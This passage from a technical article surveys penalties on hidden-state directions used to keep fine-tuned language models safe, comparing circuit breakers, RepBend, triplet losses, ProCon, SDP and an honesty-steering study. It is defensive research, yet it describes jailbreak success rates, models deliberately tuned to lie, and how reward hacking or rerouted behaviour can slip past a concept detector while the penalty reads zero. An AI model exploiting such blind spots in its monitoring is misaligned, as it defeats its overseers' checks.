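Anchored projection penalties also miss changes in the length of h that leave p the same. When h goes from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 29.85, 0), p doesn't change, so both penalties stay at zero while the next layer receives a sixth of the concept it used to. This is harmless or even welcome for a developer who wants less of the concept. But if d is a refusal direction and the developer wants to preserve refusal, the model could lose much of it while the penalty stays at zero. Anchoring the cosine as well, with (c − c₀)², would penalize this change.

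### Presence and use

All the penalties so far concern how much of a concept is present in h. Fel and colleagues call this "expression" and distinguish it from "reliance", which is how much the model's output depends on the concept. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, so removing the concept of harmfulness from its hidden states could make it less safe.

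A reliance penalty reduces how much a model's output depends on a concept without removing the concept from the hidden states. The developer picks a readout, such as the score for one class or the model's preference between two answers, estimates how much it would change if the concept changed, and squares the result. In the simplest case the readout is linear, s = w · h. A step of length 1 along the concept direction d changes s by w · d, so the penalty is (w · d)², and its gradient updates the weights w but not h.

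Fel and colleagues also ask whether gradients flow through the concept score. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own texts, so a penalty can work by making high-scoring texts rarer, even if the training program treats each score as a fixed number. Ordinary fine-tuning uses texts that someone else wrote, so a penalty has no effect unless gradients flow through the hidden states.

Letting gradients through the detector's score is riskier. When Fel and colleagues did this to penalise reward hacking, in which a model games its tests, the hacking stopped, but the original detector became much less reliable. A newly fitted linear detector could still find the concept, which suggests that the concept had moved to another direction.

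### Circuit breakers and their successors

One family of safety methods does without a concept direction. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2024 under the name circuit breakers, and its history is a good illustration of why a penalty needs a stopping point. They run harmful texts through a frozen copy of the model and through the model in training, and compare the two hidden states for each token, h_old and h_new:

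rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of h_new and h_old), on harmful texts

retain loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖, on ordinary texts

The rerouting loss penalises similarity to the model's own earlier representation of each text, h_old, so it requires no averaging over examples and avoids the risk of picking the wrong direction. But h_old encodes the text's grammar, language and topic as well as whatever makes it harmful, and the loss pushes h_new away from all of it. The model can no longer represent the text properly and tends to produce nonsense, which is acceptable for bomb-making instructions but not for a subtler fault like flattery. The loss also needs to be clipped at zero similarity, because pushing the similarity down to −1 would give the old hidden state with its sign reversed.

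At the start of training, h_new equals h_old, so the cosine is exactly 1 and, by the formula above, its gradient is zero. In exact arithmetic, this loss would never begin to move the hidden states. It does train in practice, presumably because rounding errors create the first small differences between h_new and h_old.

The growth loophole also applies to this loss. Adding a perpendicular vector about ten times as long as h_old lowers the cosine to 0.1 without removing anything, which would fit the longer hidden states that Zou and colleagues observed. Among the other targets they tried, pushing hidden states towards one fixed random vector failed to converge, and they found the cosine loss the most stable. Training with the cosine loss cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the model's score on a conversation benchmark.

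RepBend, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, replaces the cosine with a distance. On harmful texts its loss includes

−0.5 × ‖h_new − h_old‖

This term has no minimum, because its gradient stays the same size however far h_new has moved. The other three terms keep hidden states on safe texts in place, make the hidden states for unsafe prompts resemble one another, and keep the output probabilities on safe prompts close to the original. None of them limits how far h_new can move. Yousefpour and colleagues therefore stop training after a fixed number of steps, 300 for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B, chosen by trying several values. They report that the method is sometimes sensitive to the weights of the terms and may produce gibberish in some cases.

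Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, add the missing stopping point in the form of a margin m:

harmful loss = max(0, dist(h_new, centre) − dist(h_new, h_old) + m)

The centre is the average of the new hidden states for the harmful texts in the batch, and dist is a mixture of ordinary distance and cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). This is called a triplet loss because it compares three points. With m = 1,500, the loss and its gradient are zero once h_new is 1,500 units further from its old position than from the centre. A second term, with a margin of 500, keeps the hidden states of ordinary texts near their old positions and away from the centre.

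Simko and colleagues prove that the two older losses are special cases of their loss. The rerouting loss of circuit breakers has a margin of 1 in cosine distance. RepBend's loss, without its term on output probabilities, has a margin too large for training to reach.

They then compared the defences on Llama 3 8B. The attacker optimised the model's input vectors directly for 41 harmful requests, with six attempts at each. In the table, an attack on a request counts as successful if the worst answer was usably harmful. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

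| Model | Successful attacks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 75% |
| Circuit breakers | 29% | 75% |
| RepBend | 39% | 49% |
| RepBend-like loss with a margin | 7% | 74% |
| Full triplet loss | 12% | 74% |

The fourth row is the most informative about margins. Adding a margin to a loss much like RepBend's removed nearly all the damage to mathematics performance and most of the successful attacks. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the margin's effect, since Simko and colleagues also changed the distance measure and tested the RepBend model its developers had published instead of training their own. The difference between 7% and 12% is only two requests.

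An unbounded term doesn't always damage the model. On Mistral 7B, RepBend left GSM8K accuracy at 42%, the same as the original model's. In Yousefpour and colleagues' own tests of Llama 3 8B, the average over eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell by just over one point. That is hard to reconcile with the drop to 49%, because a 26-point fall on GSM8K alone should have lowered the average by more than three points. The two groups may have run the benchmark differently. The most likely explanation is that RepBend can work well if training stops at the right time, and that a margin makes the timing much less critical.

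### The forms compared

In this table, c₀ and p₀ are values in the original model, and p_ref is the average projection on texts without the concept.

| Penalty | Minimum | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine, c | c = −1 | Pushes towards the opposite of the concept; tokens offset each other; growth of the rest of h lowers positive values |
| Squared cosine, c² | c = 0 | Pushes harmless negative values up; weak near zero; growth lowers it |
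| Clipped cosine, max(0, c) | Any c ≤ 0 | Growth lowers it; an off-centre average shifts the cut-off |
| Squared projection, p² | p = 0 | Zero may not be neutral; shrinking h lowers it |
| Projection from a reference, (p − p_ref)² | p = p_ref | Needs a good sample of concept-free texts; misses changes in length |
| Anchored projection, (p − p₀)² | p = p₀ | Penalises improvements; misses dilution by growth |
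| One-sided anchored projection, max(0, p − p₀)² | Any p ≤ p₀ | Leaves existing faults alone; sets no limit on decreases |
| Anchored cosine, (c − c₀)² | c = c₀ | Penalises improvements; weak for long hidden states |
| Circuit-breaker rerouting loss | h_new perpendicular to h_old, or beyond | No gradient at the exact start; disrupts the whole text, not one concept |
| RepBend distance term | None | Never stops pushing, so the result depends on when training ends |
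| Triplet loss | Any point that satisfies the margin | The right margin depends on how long the model's hidden states are |

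## Balancing the penalty against the cross-entropy loss

At each training step, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient g_task and the penalty has a gradient g_pen, both with respect to the trainable weights. The optimiser moves the weights against g_task + λ g_pen. If the gradients point in broadly similar directions, one step can lower both losses. If they point in opposing directions, lowering either loss tends to raise the other, and the result depends on λ.

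### Gradient conflict

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. They fine-tuned chat models on data with varying shares of harmful examples, and compared the task gradient with the gradient of a loss that keeps the model refusing harmful requests. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. That is a substantial conflict, because two unrelated gradients across one million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001. *NeuronGuard* (2026), another method for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, reports conflict in a large fraction of training steps.

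Low conflict doesn't guarantee safety, though. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples whose gradients were the least similar to those of harmful training data. The model gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples and 6% before fine-tuning. A gradient only describes how the loss changes over a very small step from the current weights, and training takes many steps.

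A base-anchored penalty can conflict with the cross-entropy loss only after the hidden states have drifted from their base-model values. The penalty then pushes them back, and the two gradients oppose each other if further drift would still lower the cross-entropy loss.

### Where training settles

A one-dimensional example shows how the balance works. Let z be a hidden state's position along a concept direction, starting at 0, and suppose the task loss is lowest at z = 4:

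total loss = ½(z − 4)² + ½λz²

Moving z up by a small amount lowers the task loss by 4 − z per unit and raises the penalty by λz per unit. Training moves z up as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and settles where they are equal:

4 − z = λz, so z = 4/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, z settles at 2 and the task loss falls from 8 to 2. At λ = 9, z settles at 0.4 and the task loss falls only to 6.48, so the stronger penalty prevents most of the learning. However large λ is, z never returns exactly to 0, because the slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as z approaches 0, while the slope of the task loss does not. An absolute-value penalty, λ|z|, has slope λ at every positive z, so z settles at 4 − λ when λ is below 4 and at exactly 0 when λ is larger.

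At the point where the penalty and the cross-entropy loss balance, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This is also true of a model with billions of weights, wherever training settles and neither gradient is zero. Opposing gradients late in training therefore don't mean that something has gone wrong.

### A route the penalty misses

Now suppose the model can also produce the behaviour through another part of the hidden state, u, which the penalty doesn't cover and which has a tenth of the effect:

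behaviour = z + 0.1u

task loss = ½(z + 0.1u − 4)²

Let the penalty be strong enough to hold z at 0. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, u then grows at a rate of 0.1(4 − 0.1u). Starting from u = 0, this gives

behaviour = 4(1 − e^(−0.01t))

At t = 10 the behaviour is about 0.38, and a developer who stopped there would think the penalty had prevented more than 90% of it. At t = 300 it is 3.80, a level it would have reached at about t = 3 without the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the behaviour take about 100 times as long to reach that level but doesn't prevent it, and the penalty's value is zero the whole time.

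Raising λ doesn't help. For any finite λ, z rises at first and then falls back to 0 as u replaces it, and training ends with u = 40 and both losses at zero. To a developer watching the two losses, this would look like complete success. Adding a penalty on u itself limits the behaviour. With weight decay of ½ × 0.01 × u², for example, the behaviour levels off at 2. The return of misalignment during long training in BLOCK-EM is consistent with this explanation.

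Rerouting is a problem only when the developer wants to prevent the behaviour, as with lying, and so wants to block every route. When the behaviour is solving mathematics problems, and z is the position along a refusal direction that the training would otherwise disturb, the developer wants the model to learn through u. The two methods below aim to protect refusals in this way while the model learns something else.

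### ProCon

Du and colleagues developed ProCon, short for "projection constraint", to stop instruction tuning from weakening refusals. It holds a useful direction in place and does not push hidden states away from an unwanted one, so its results are only indirect evidence about penalties that do.

The method responds to the drift of the refusal direction that they had observed in ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2 7B it was largest in the middle layers, though the deep layers also drifted strongly. ProCon penalises the change in each hidden state's projection onto the original refusal direction:

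penalty = sum of |p − p₀| over all layers and all answer tokens

Du and colleagues used weights of 0.1 or 0.2 for a light penalty and 1 or 2 for a strong one. A strong penalty throughout training protected refusals better, but the model learned less. They therefore tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs, then ten epochs with no penalty. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data of 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues.

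In the table, the first number in each cell is the average success rate across six kinds of attack, from plain harmful requests to automatically generated jailbreaks. The second is accuracy on 500 new reasoning problems.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
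| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Light penalty, safety examples | 17.0% / 66.8% | 12.5% / 76.8% | 21.2% / 75.8% |
| Strong early penalty, safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, and the early strong phase outperformed the light penalty on every model. The success rate is a crude measure because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but harmfulness scores from GPT-4o showed much the same pattern.

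The penalty's contribution is less clear once the safety examples are included. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning with the same 1,000 examples, so the light penalty roughly halved the rate. In a separate experiment on school mathematics problems, the rate was 40.6% with the examples alone and 9.5% with the early strong penalty added. But Du and colleagues give no examples-only result for Llama 3 or Qwen2. On Llama 3, the light penalty barely worked until they added the examples, so the examples may account for most of the improvement there. Without safety examples, an earlier method called SWAT, which shifts more of the learning to parts of the network that affect safety less, also did better than ProCon on Llama 3 (31.4%), though worse on the other two models.

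Du and colleagues also recomputed the refusal direction after training and found that it stayed closer to the original with ProCon. This fits their view that drift causes the loss of refusals but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also restrains other changes in the model.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

The Safety-Direction Penalty (SDP) of Zhu and colleagues also anchors a refusal direction, but it squares the change in projection and averages over a limited range of layers. They estimated the direction from 520 harmful requests, each followed once by a refusal and once by a compliant reply. All the refusals had the same wording, so the direction may partly represent that wording.

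They had some reason to expect a conflict between reasoning and refusal. They computed a second direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions, and compared it with the refusal direction after correcting for the uneven spread of hidden states. The cosine between the two was negative throughout the middle and deep layers, though it averaged only about −0.13 in the layers they first penalised.

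To choose those layers, they fine-tuned each model without a penalty and measured how much each layer changed. They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among texts in two sets of hidden states. They then divided each layer's change on 300 harmful requests by its change on 300 ordinary ones. This ratio peaked in layers 20–26 of Qwen2.5-3B, where it reached 2.27, and in layers 15–19 of the 7B model, where it was 1.25–1.50.

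CKA is an odd choice for this purpose because it subtracts the average hidden state from each set before comparing them. If fine-tuning moved the hidden states of all harmful requests the same distance along the refusal direction, CKA would not detect the shift.

Zhu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. After fine-tuning, these could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. They conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. The first result is solid, but the second is weaker because the original 3B model refused about 91% of the requests, so even before fine-tuning a classifier could hardly do better than always guessing "refuse". The first layer where one did better was layer 18, where it scored 92.3% against 91.7%.

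The next table gives the results for the final choice of layers, 19–32 in the 3B model and 15–19 in the 7B model. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
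| 3B fine-tuned | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B with SDP | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B fine-tuned | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7B with SDP | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

Both safety measures return to about the levels they had before fine-tuning, so SDP is only worthwhile if the penalised models learned something from the fine-tuning. The benchmarks give little clear evidence that they did. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the 3B model with SDP scores about as well as guessing.

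The safety scores also don't show that the penalty changed the model's answers without restoring its original behaviour. The judge counted 270 of the 3B model's 300 answers as refusals. In 125 of these, the model had got stuck in a reasoning loop, and in another 56 it had looped and produced some harmful content before its output ended. Zhu and colleagues had removed the model's thinking before the judge saw the answers. Such loops were rarer when they penalised fewer layers (81 answers with layers 20–26, and 33 with only layers 20 and 21).

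On harmful requests, SDP cut the 7B model's use of its new style of extended thinking from 60% to 18% of answers, but 42% of those answers were still harmful, about the same as before.

Zhu and colleagues did not compare SDP with other defences. They tested it on only these two models because ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken safety while leaving reasoning intact in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma fulfilled 5.0% of harmful requests, down from 12.7%.

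### Setting the weight

A penalty weight from one paper is a poor guide to the weight needed in another. ProCon's penalty is a sum over layers and tokens, while SDP's is an average over layers, so penalising 14 layers instead of 7 halves the weight on each layer in SDP. Hidden states also differ in scale between models. On harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning moved the 7B model's hidden states by about 7 units along the refusal direction in the first set of layers, and the 3B model's by about half a unit. With the same λ, a squared penalty on these shifts is roughly 200 times larger in the 7B model.

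Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for both. They also varied the weight on the 3B model, with layers 19–32 penalised:

| λ | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 64.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 10.3% | 67.4% | 26.8% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 67.7% | 23.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 66.5% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 66.6% | 27.7% |

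In the one-dimensional example, a larger λ always means less movement. In the table, however, the smallest weight gave the fewest harmful answers, and a weight ten times larger nearly removed the benefit. Noise in the judging can't explain this, since repeated judgings of the same answers varied by at most 1.3 points. The most likely explanation is that training runs vary a good deal by chance, and each weight seems to have had only one run. If so, the table is weak evidence for 0.5 or any other value.

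A penalty that protects refusals very well may lower accuracy on other tasks. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the model and train small edits to its hidden states, with a squared penalty on the part of each edit that lies in a refusal subspace. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.9% of the attacks in one benchmark, compared with 70.5% after LoRA training. But its accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% after LoRA training. Replacing LoRA with edits may explain part of both differences, although edits without the penalty also damaged refusals.

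Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed weights in general, because a weight sets a trade-off and not a level. In the one-dimensional example, a developer who wants z to stay at or below 0.5 needs λ = 7. If the task loss were lowest at 8 instead of 4, the same λ would leave z at 1. In one of their examples, which required half of a network's weights to be zero, finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs. They recommend stating a limit ε and adjusting λ during training, with a step size η:

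λ ← max(0, λ + η(penalty − ε))

On a small classification task, this method met the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, while none of the same 20 values met it when used as a fixed penalty weight. The method is harder to apply to representation penalties because nobody knows how far a projection can drift before a model becomes unsafe. Ramirez and colleagues accept that ordinary penalties may suit proxies like the projection, which have no clear threshold.

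Yi and colleagues avoid the compromise differently. When the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, they remove the conflicting part:

g_task ← g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

When harmful examples made up a quarter of the training data, Gemma 3 4B gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning with the penalty, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy stayed at 94%. Such methods often double or triple the compute needed for training, according to *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026).

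Neither technique would prevent rerouting if the developer applied it to a representation penalty. In the two-route example, the penalty has no gradient along u, so there is no gradient conflict to remove, and no limit is violated that would cause λ to increase. But Yi and colleagues' safety loss depends on the model's outputs, so it can respond to a change made through any route.

### Setting the schedule

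The case for a strong early penalty is fairly good. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps of harmless fine-tuning. If a developer raised λ slowly from zero, the penalty would still be weak during those steps.

More surprisingly, ProCon's benefit survives ten epochs without any penalty. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large, damaging updates, and that later updates are milder. The two-route example shows a similar effect. If the developer holds z at 0 until t = 300 and then drops the penalty, the behaviour is already at 3.80, so there is little left to gain and z rises only to about 0.2, instead of the 3.96 it would have reached with no penalty at all. Task accuracy hardly improved during the penalised epochs, which counts against this explanation. But the models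 may already have learned the format and style of the answers, which could account for much of the early loss.

The length of the early phase needs tuning for each model. About four epochs were enough for the Llama models, while Qwen2 needed around sixteen. Extending ordinary fine-tuning to the same length made the models less safe, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. Keeping a very light penalty (0.001 or 0.01) after the early phase had small and inconsistent effects.

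An early penalty also helped, though less, when the training data contained harmful examples. With 100 such examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 56.0% with a light penalty throughout, and 39.8% with a strong early penalty.

Any test of a schedule should run for as long as the real training will, because a useless penalty could look effective in a short LoRA run. With 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues found that LoRA alone kept Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers at 2.4%, compared with 75.4% when they trained all the weights. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate was 44.8%.

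### Choosing the layers

Penalising only the last layer works poorly. When Du and colleagues tried it with the light penalty, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 28.8% when they penalised every layer. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 (69.7% and 62.7%) and Qwen2 (46.1% and 36.3%), and task accuracy hardly changed.

Zhu and colleagues got the fewest harmful answers with the widest range in the 3B model, but with the narrower of two ranges in the 7B model:

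| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

In the 3B model, the hidden states moved along the refusal direction in the layers the penalty did not cover. When it covered layers 20–26, the later layers moved as far as they had without any penalty. When it covered only layers 20 and 21, the next five layers moved 2.8 times as far. Zhu and colleagues therefore extended the range to layer 32, stopping where the CKA ratio came close to 1.

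In the 7B results, less movement didn't always mean more safety. Penalising layers 15–19 restored refusals even though the last three layers still moved by about 104 units, the same as without a penalty. Penalising the wider range cut this to 47 units, but the model became less safe. Zhu and colleagues attribute the large movements to the scale of hidden states in the last layers, and the worse result to interference with layers needed for ordinary learning. Chance differences between runs could also partly explain the worse result. Zhu and colleagues used the same 300 harmful requests to choose the layers and to report the final scores, which probably makes SDP look somewhat better than it is.

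Other work points to the deepest layers. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which check text for harmful content, and finds that drift is concentrated in the last 35% of the layers. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's hidden state from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, restoring 97% of the model's initial preference for refusing. But a model computes its next-token probabilities from that state alone, so copying it almost amounts to copying the output, which makes the experiment poor evidence that the final layer is the one to penalise.

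A reasonable starting point is to penalise a continuous range of middle and late layers and record how far the unpenalised layers move. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested another option, which is to freeze the later layers.

### Choosing the tokens and training texts

Du and colleagues penalise every answer token. Their formula leaves out the last token of the prompt, although they measured the refusal direction there and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. Zhu and colleagues define movement at the last token of a text. The answers in their training examples average about 2,400 tokens, so a penalty on that token alone covers very little of each example. Neither group compared different choices of token. For refusal, it seems sensible to include the end of the prompt and the first few answer tokens, since these usually determine whether the model refuses or complies.

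The penalty also measures movement only on the training texts. Harmless instructions lie mostly on one side of the refusal direction, and Du and colleagues added their safety examples partly to cover the other side. These examples also halved the number of penalised epochs the models needed. SDP uses no safety examples in training, which is convenient for a developer who has none, but it means that training includes no check on how the model handles harmful requests.

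Training on safety examples is a strong method even without the penalty. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. If a developer has safety examples, the penalty is worth comparing with simply training on them.

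## Worked example: an honesty direction in Llama 2

In 2024, Ackerman ran a comparison of this kind for honesty, using Llama-2-13b-chat. Ackerman trained some copies of the model on a cosine loss combined with cross-entropy, trained others on cross-entropy alone, and steered the original model without training it. This was an early direct test of the combined loss. The model dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current ones, and the most interesting results come from only 41 prompts.

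Ackerman ran two versions of the experiment, with different vectors and losses. The first was a project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. Ackerman published it in July 2024 and also posted it on a forum. The second is a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The account below starts with the paper.

### Extracting the vector

The training data were true and false statements, each with the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". Every statement appeared twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be always honest, followed by the correct answer, and once with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest "when it serves you", followed by the wrong answer. Ackerman recorded hidden states at the last 22 tokens of the prompt and at the answer, and took the difference in means between the honest and dishonest prompts at every layer and position.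 Ackerman then checked which words scored highest when each vector was multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and how well the vector separated the two kinds of prompt. The promising vectors were then tested as steering vectors on a separate set of simple facts.

The chosen vector came from a position about seven tokens before the answer. A hidden state there can depend only on earlier tokens, so the correct and incorrect answers can't affect it. The statement is the same in both copies, so the difference between their hidden states can only come from the two instructions. The vector is therefore a direction for having been told to be honest. Only the behavioural tests can show whether it also controls honesty.

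### The combined loss

Ackerman tuned layers 11 to 17 of the model's 40. Within them, training changed only the attention value matrix, which determines what information attention takes from each token, and the attention output matrix, which writes the result into the residual stream. Attention had worked best in a search over the parts of each layer. The training texts were the same statements without the instructions about honesty.

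If c is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the target vector, the first part of the loss is

cosine loss = 0.5 × (1 − c)/2

This value is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.25 when they are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are opposite. Ackerman used the honesty vector as the target for one model, called honesty-tuned, and its opposite for another, called dishonesty-tuned.

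The second part was a cross-entropy loss with a lower weight, which Ackerman added to keep the model's output from degenerating. Here cross-entropy limits what the model learns from the cosine loss, whereas in the previous section's methods the penalty limits what it learns from cross-entropy. Some limit is necessary because a cosine of 1 would leave no room in the hidden state for information about the question.

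For comparison, Ackerman used cross-entropy alone to train a "truth-tuned" model with the correct letter as the target and a "lie-tuned" model with the incorrect letter. This training updated all the weight matrices in the same layers, not just two, so the two kinds of model differ in more than their loss.

### Simple facts and common misconceptions

The original model was already good at telling true statements from false ones. Honesty tuning and truth tuning improved it slightly. Dishonesty tuning and lie tuning were both better than steering at making it answer wrongly.

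A harder test used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains. Steering had little effect on the model's answers. Honesty tuning significantly improved them, and dishonesty tuning made the model endorse more misconceptions than lie tuning did. But TruthfulQA mainly tests factual correctness, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) points out, so a model that has learned the ten-percent myth as fact gives a wrong answer without lying.

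### Open-ended answers

The 41 open-ended prompts are a better test because they are quite unlike the training data. Twenty are morally ambiguous questions, such as what to do with a lost wallet full of cash. The other 21 give the model a reason to lie. In one, it plays a travel agent on commission, and a customer asks whether anyone has complained about a resort that has received many complaints.

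GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each answer with the original model's and picked the more honest one. They judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and Ackerman counted a tie if the choice changed. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of prompts on which the rater's choices showed a change in the intended direction, and the second is the percentage on which they showed the opposite change. The rest were ties.

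| Model | Moral questions, Claude | Moral questions, GPT-4 | Lying prompts, Claude | Lying prompts, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards honesty | 60 / 20 | 50 / 20 | 62 / 38 | 52 / 38 |
| Truth-tuned | 30 / 30 | 30 / 35 | 33 / 24 | 38 / 14 |
| Honesty-tuned | 65 / 15 | 60 / 15 | 71 / 19 | 76 / 10 |
| Steered towards dishonesty | 80 / 5 | 85 / 10 | 71 / 19 | 52 / 29 |
| Lie-tuned | 30 / 35 | 40 / 25 | 38 / 14 | 43 / 19 |
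| Dishonesty-tuned | 65 / 15 | 70 / 20 | 86 / 14 | 81 / 14 |

All eight results for the models trained with the cosine loss are statistically significant at the 5% level. Only three of the eight steering results are significant, all for steering towards dishonesty, and none of the eight results for the models trained on cross-entropy alone are. After a strict correction for making eight tests, three of the cosine results remain significant, all on the lying prompts.

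The lying prompts are also the cleaner measure of honesty. The dishonesty-tuned model's reply about the wallet described keeping the cash and perhaps buying a nice meal, which is bad conduct but openly stated. The honesty-tuned model's reply about what to tell a child about Santa Claus suggested explaining that "he isn't a real person who brings us presents".

Ackerman also compared the trained models on all 41 prompts. Claude judged the honesty-tuned model more honest than the truth-tuned one on 61% of prompts and less honest on 27%. GPT-4's figures were 56% and 24%, and both results were only just significant. The gap between the dishonesty-tuned and lie-tuned models was much larger. But the truth-tuned and lie-tuned models had been trained with cross-entropy only on which letter to choose, so it isn't surprising that their answers of up to 150 tokens hardly changed. Training on full honest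 answers would have been a stronger baseline, and so would instructing the model to be honest, since the vector came from that instruction.

The advantage over steering is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Claude preferred the honesty-tuned model on 51% of the 41 prompts and the steered model on 27% (p = 0.13). GPT-4 preferred them on 54% and 27%, respectively (p = 0.10). The gap was smaller for dishonesty, with p-values of 0.37 and 0.66. On the moral questions, steering towards dishonesty changed the original model's answers more than tuning did. There are too few prompts to tell whether tuning is somewhat better than steering or no better.

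Ackerman checked for general damage by measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss) on Wikipedia text. The tuned models' perplexity was about the same as the original's. This makes severe damage unlikely, but perplexity is a weak test of reasoning or following instructions. Ackerman also noticed that small changes to a prompt seemed to affect the tuned models more than the original, and that tuning too strongly produced gibberish.

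### Later tests of tuning towards honesty

Other researchers have since tested a similar method, LoRRA, on MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. LoRRA trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the hidden states that steering would create. Its loss is the distance to those states, so it constrains the length of a hidden state as well as its direction. MASK is used to elicit a model's belief under neutral conditions, then check whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure.

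*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that LoRRA and an honesty prompt each made the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models more honest, but neither eliminated lying. The prompt alone improved the 13B model's honesty by 8.8%, so it is worth including as a baseline.

Góral and colleagues compared tuning with steering on newer models and got the opposite of Ackerman's ranking. LoRRA-style tuning made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B more honest, but steering helped more than tuning when its strength followed a bell curve across the layers, raising the Llama model's score from 20.8 to 38.0 and the Qwen model's from 27.0 to 33.9. Steering at a single layer lowered the Qwen model's score to 24.4. Comparisons of tuning and steering therefore depend heavily on how well the steering is set up. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these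 methods, treats the choice between changing weights and changing activations as an open question.

### Tuning the direction out

Only the earlier version includes a model trained to lose the honesty direction. In that version, Ackerman extracted the vector differently, from the hidden states at the final token. These varied most along a direction that tracked the answer letter, so Ackerman used the direction with the second most variation, which tracked honesty. The extraction method can affect the honesty direction found. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a difference in means with the weights of a linear classifier. The two methods gave nearly the same honesty direction in a Llama model, but in a Qwen model the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.80.

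This earlier version used only the cosine term as its loss. Ackerman had tried adding a token loss, but found it "just too tricky to get right, and ultimately unnecessary". The paper later included a token loss in the method. The models tuned for dishonesty did well on the true-or-false questions in the paper, whereas in the earlier version they had either called everything false or chosen almost at random. The token loss may explain the improvement, but the vector also changed between versions.

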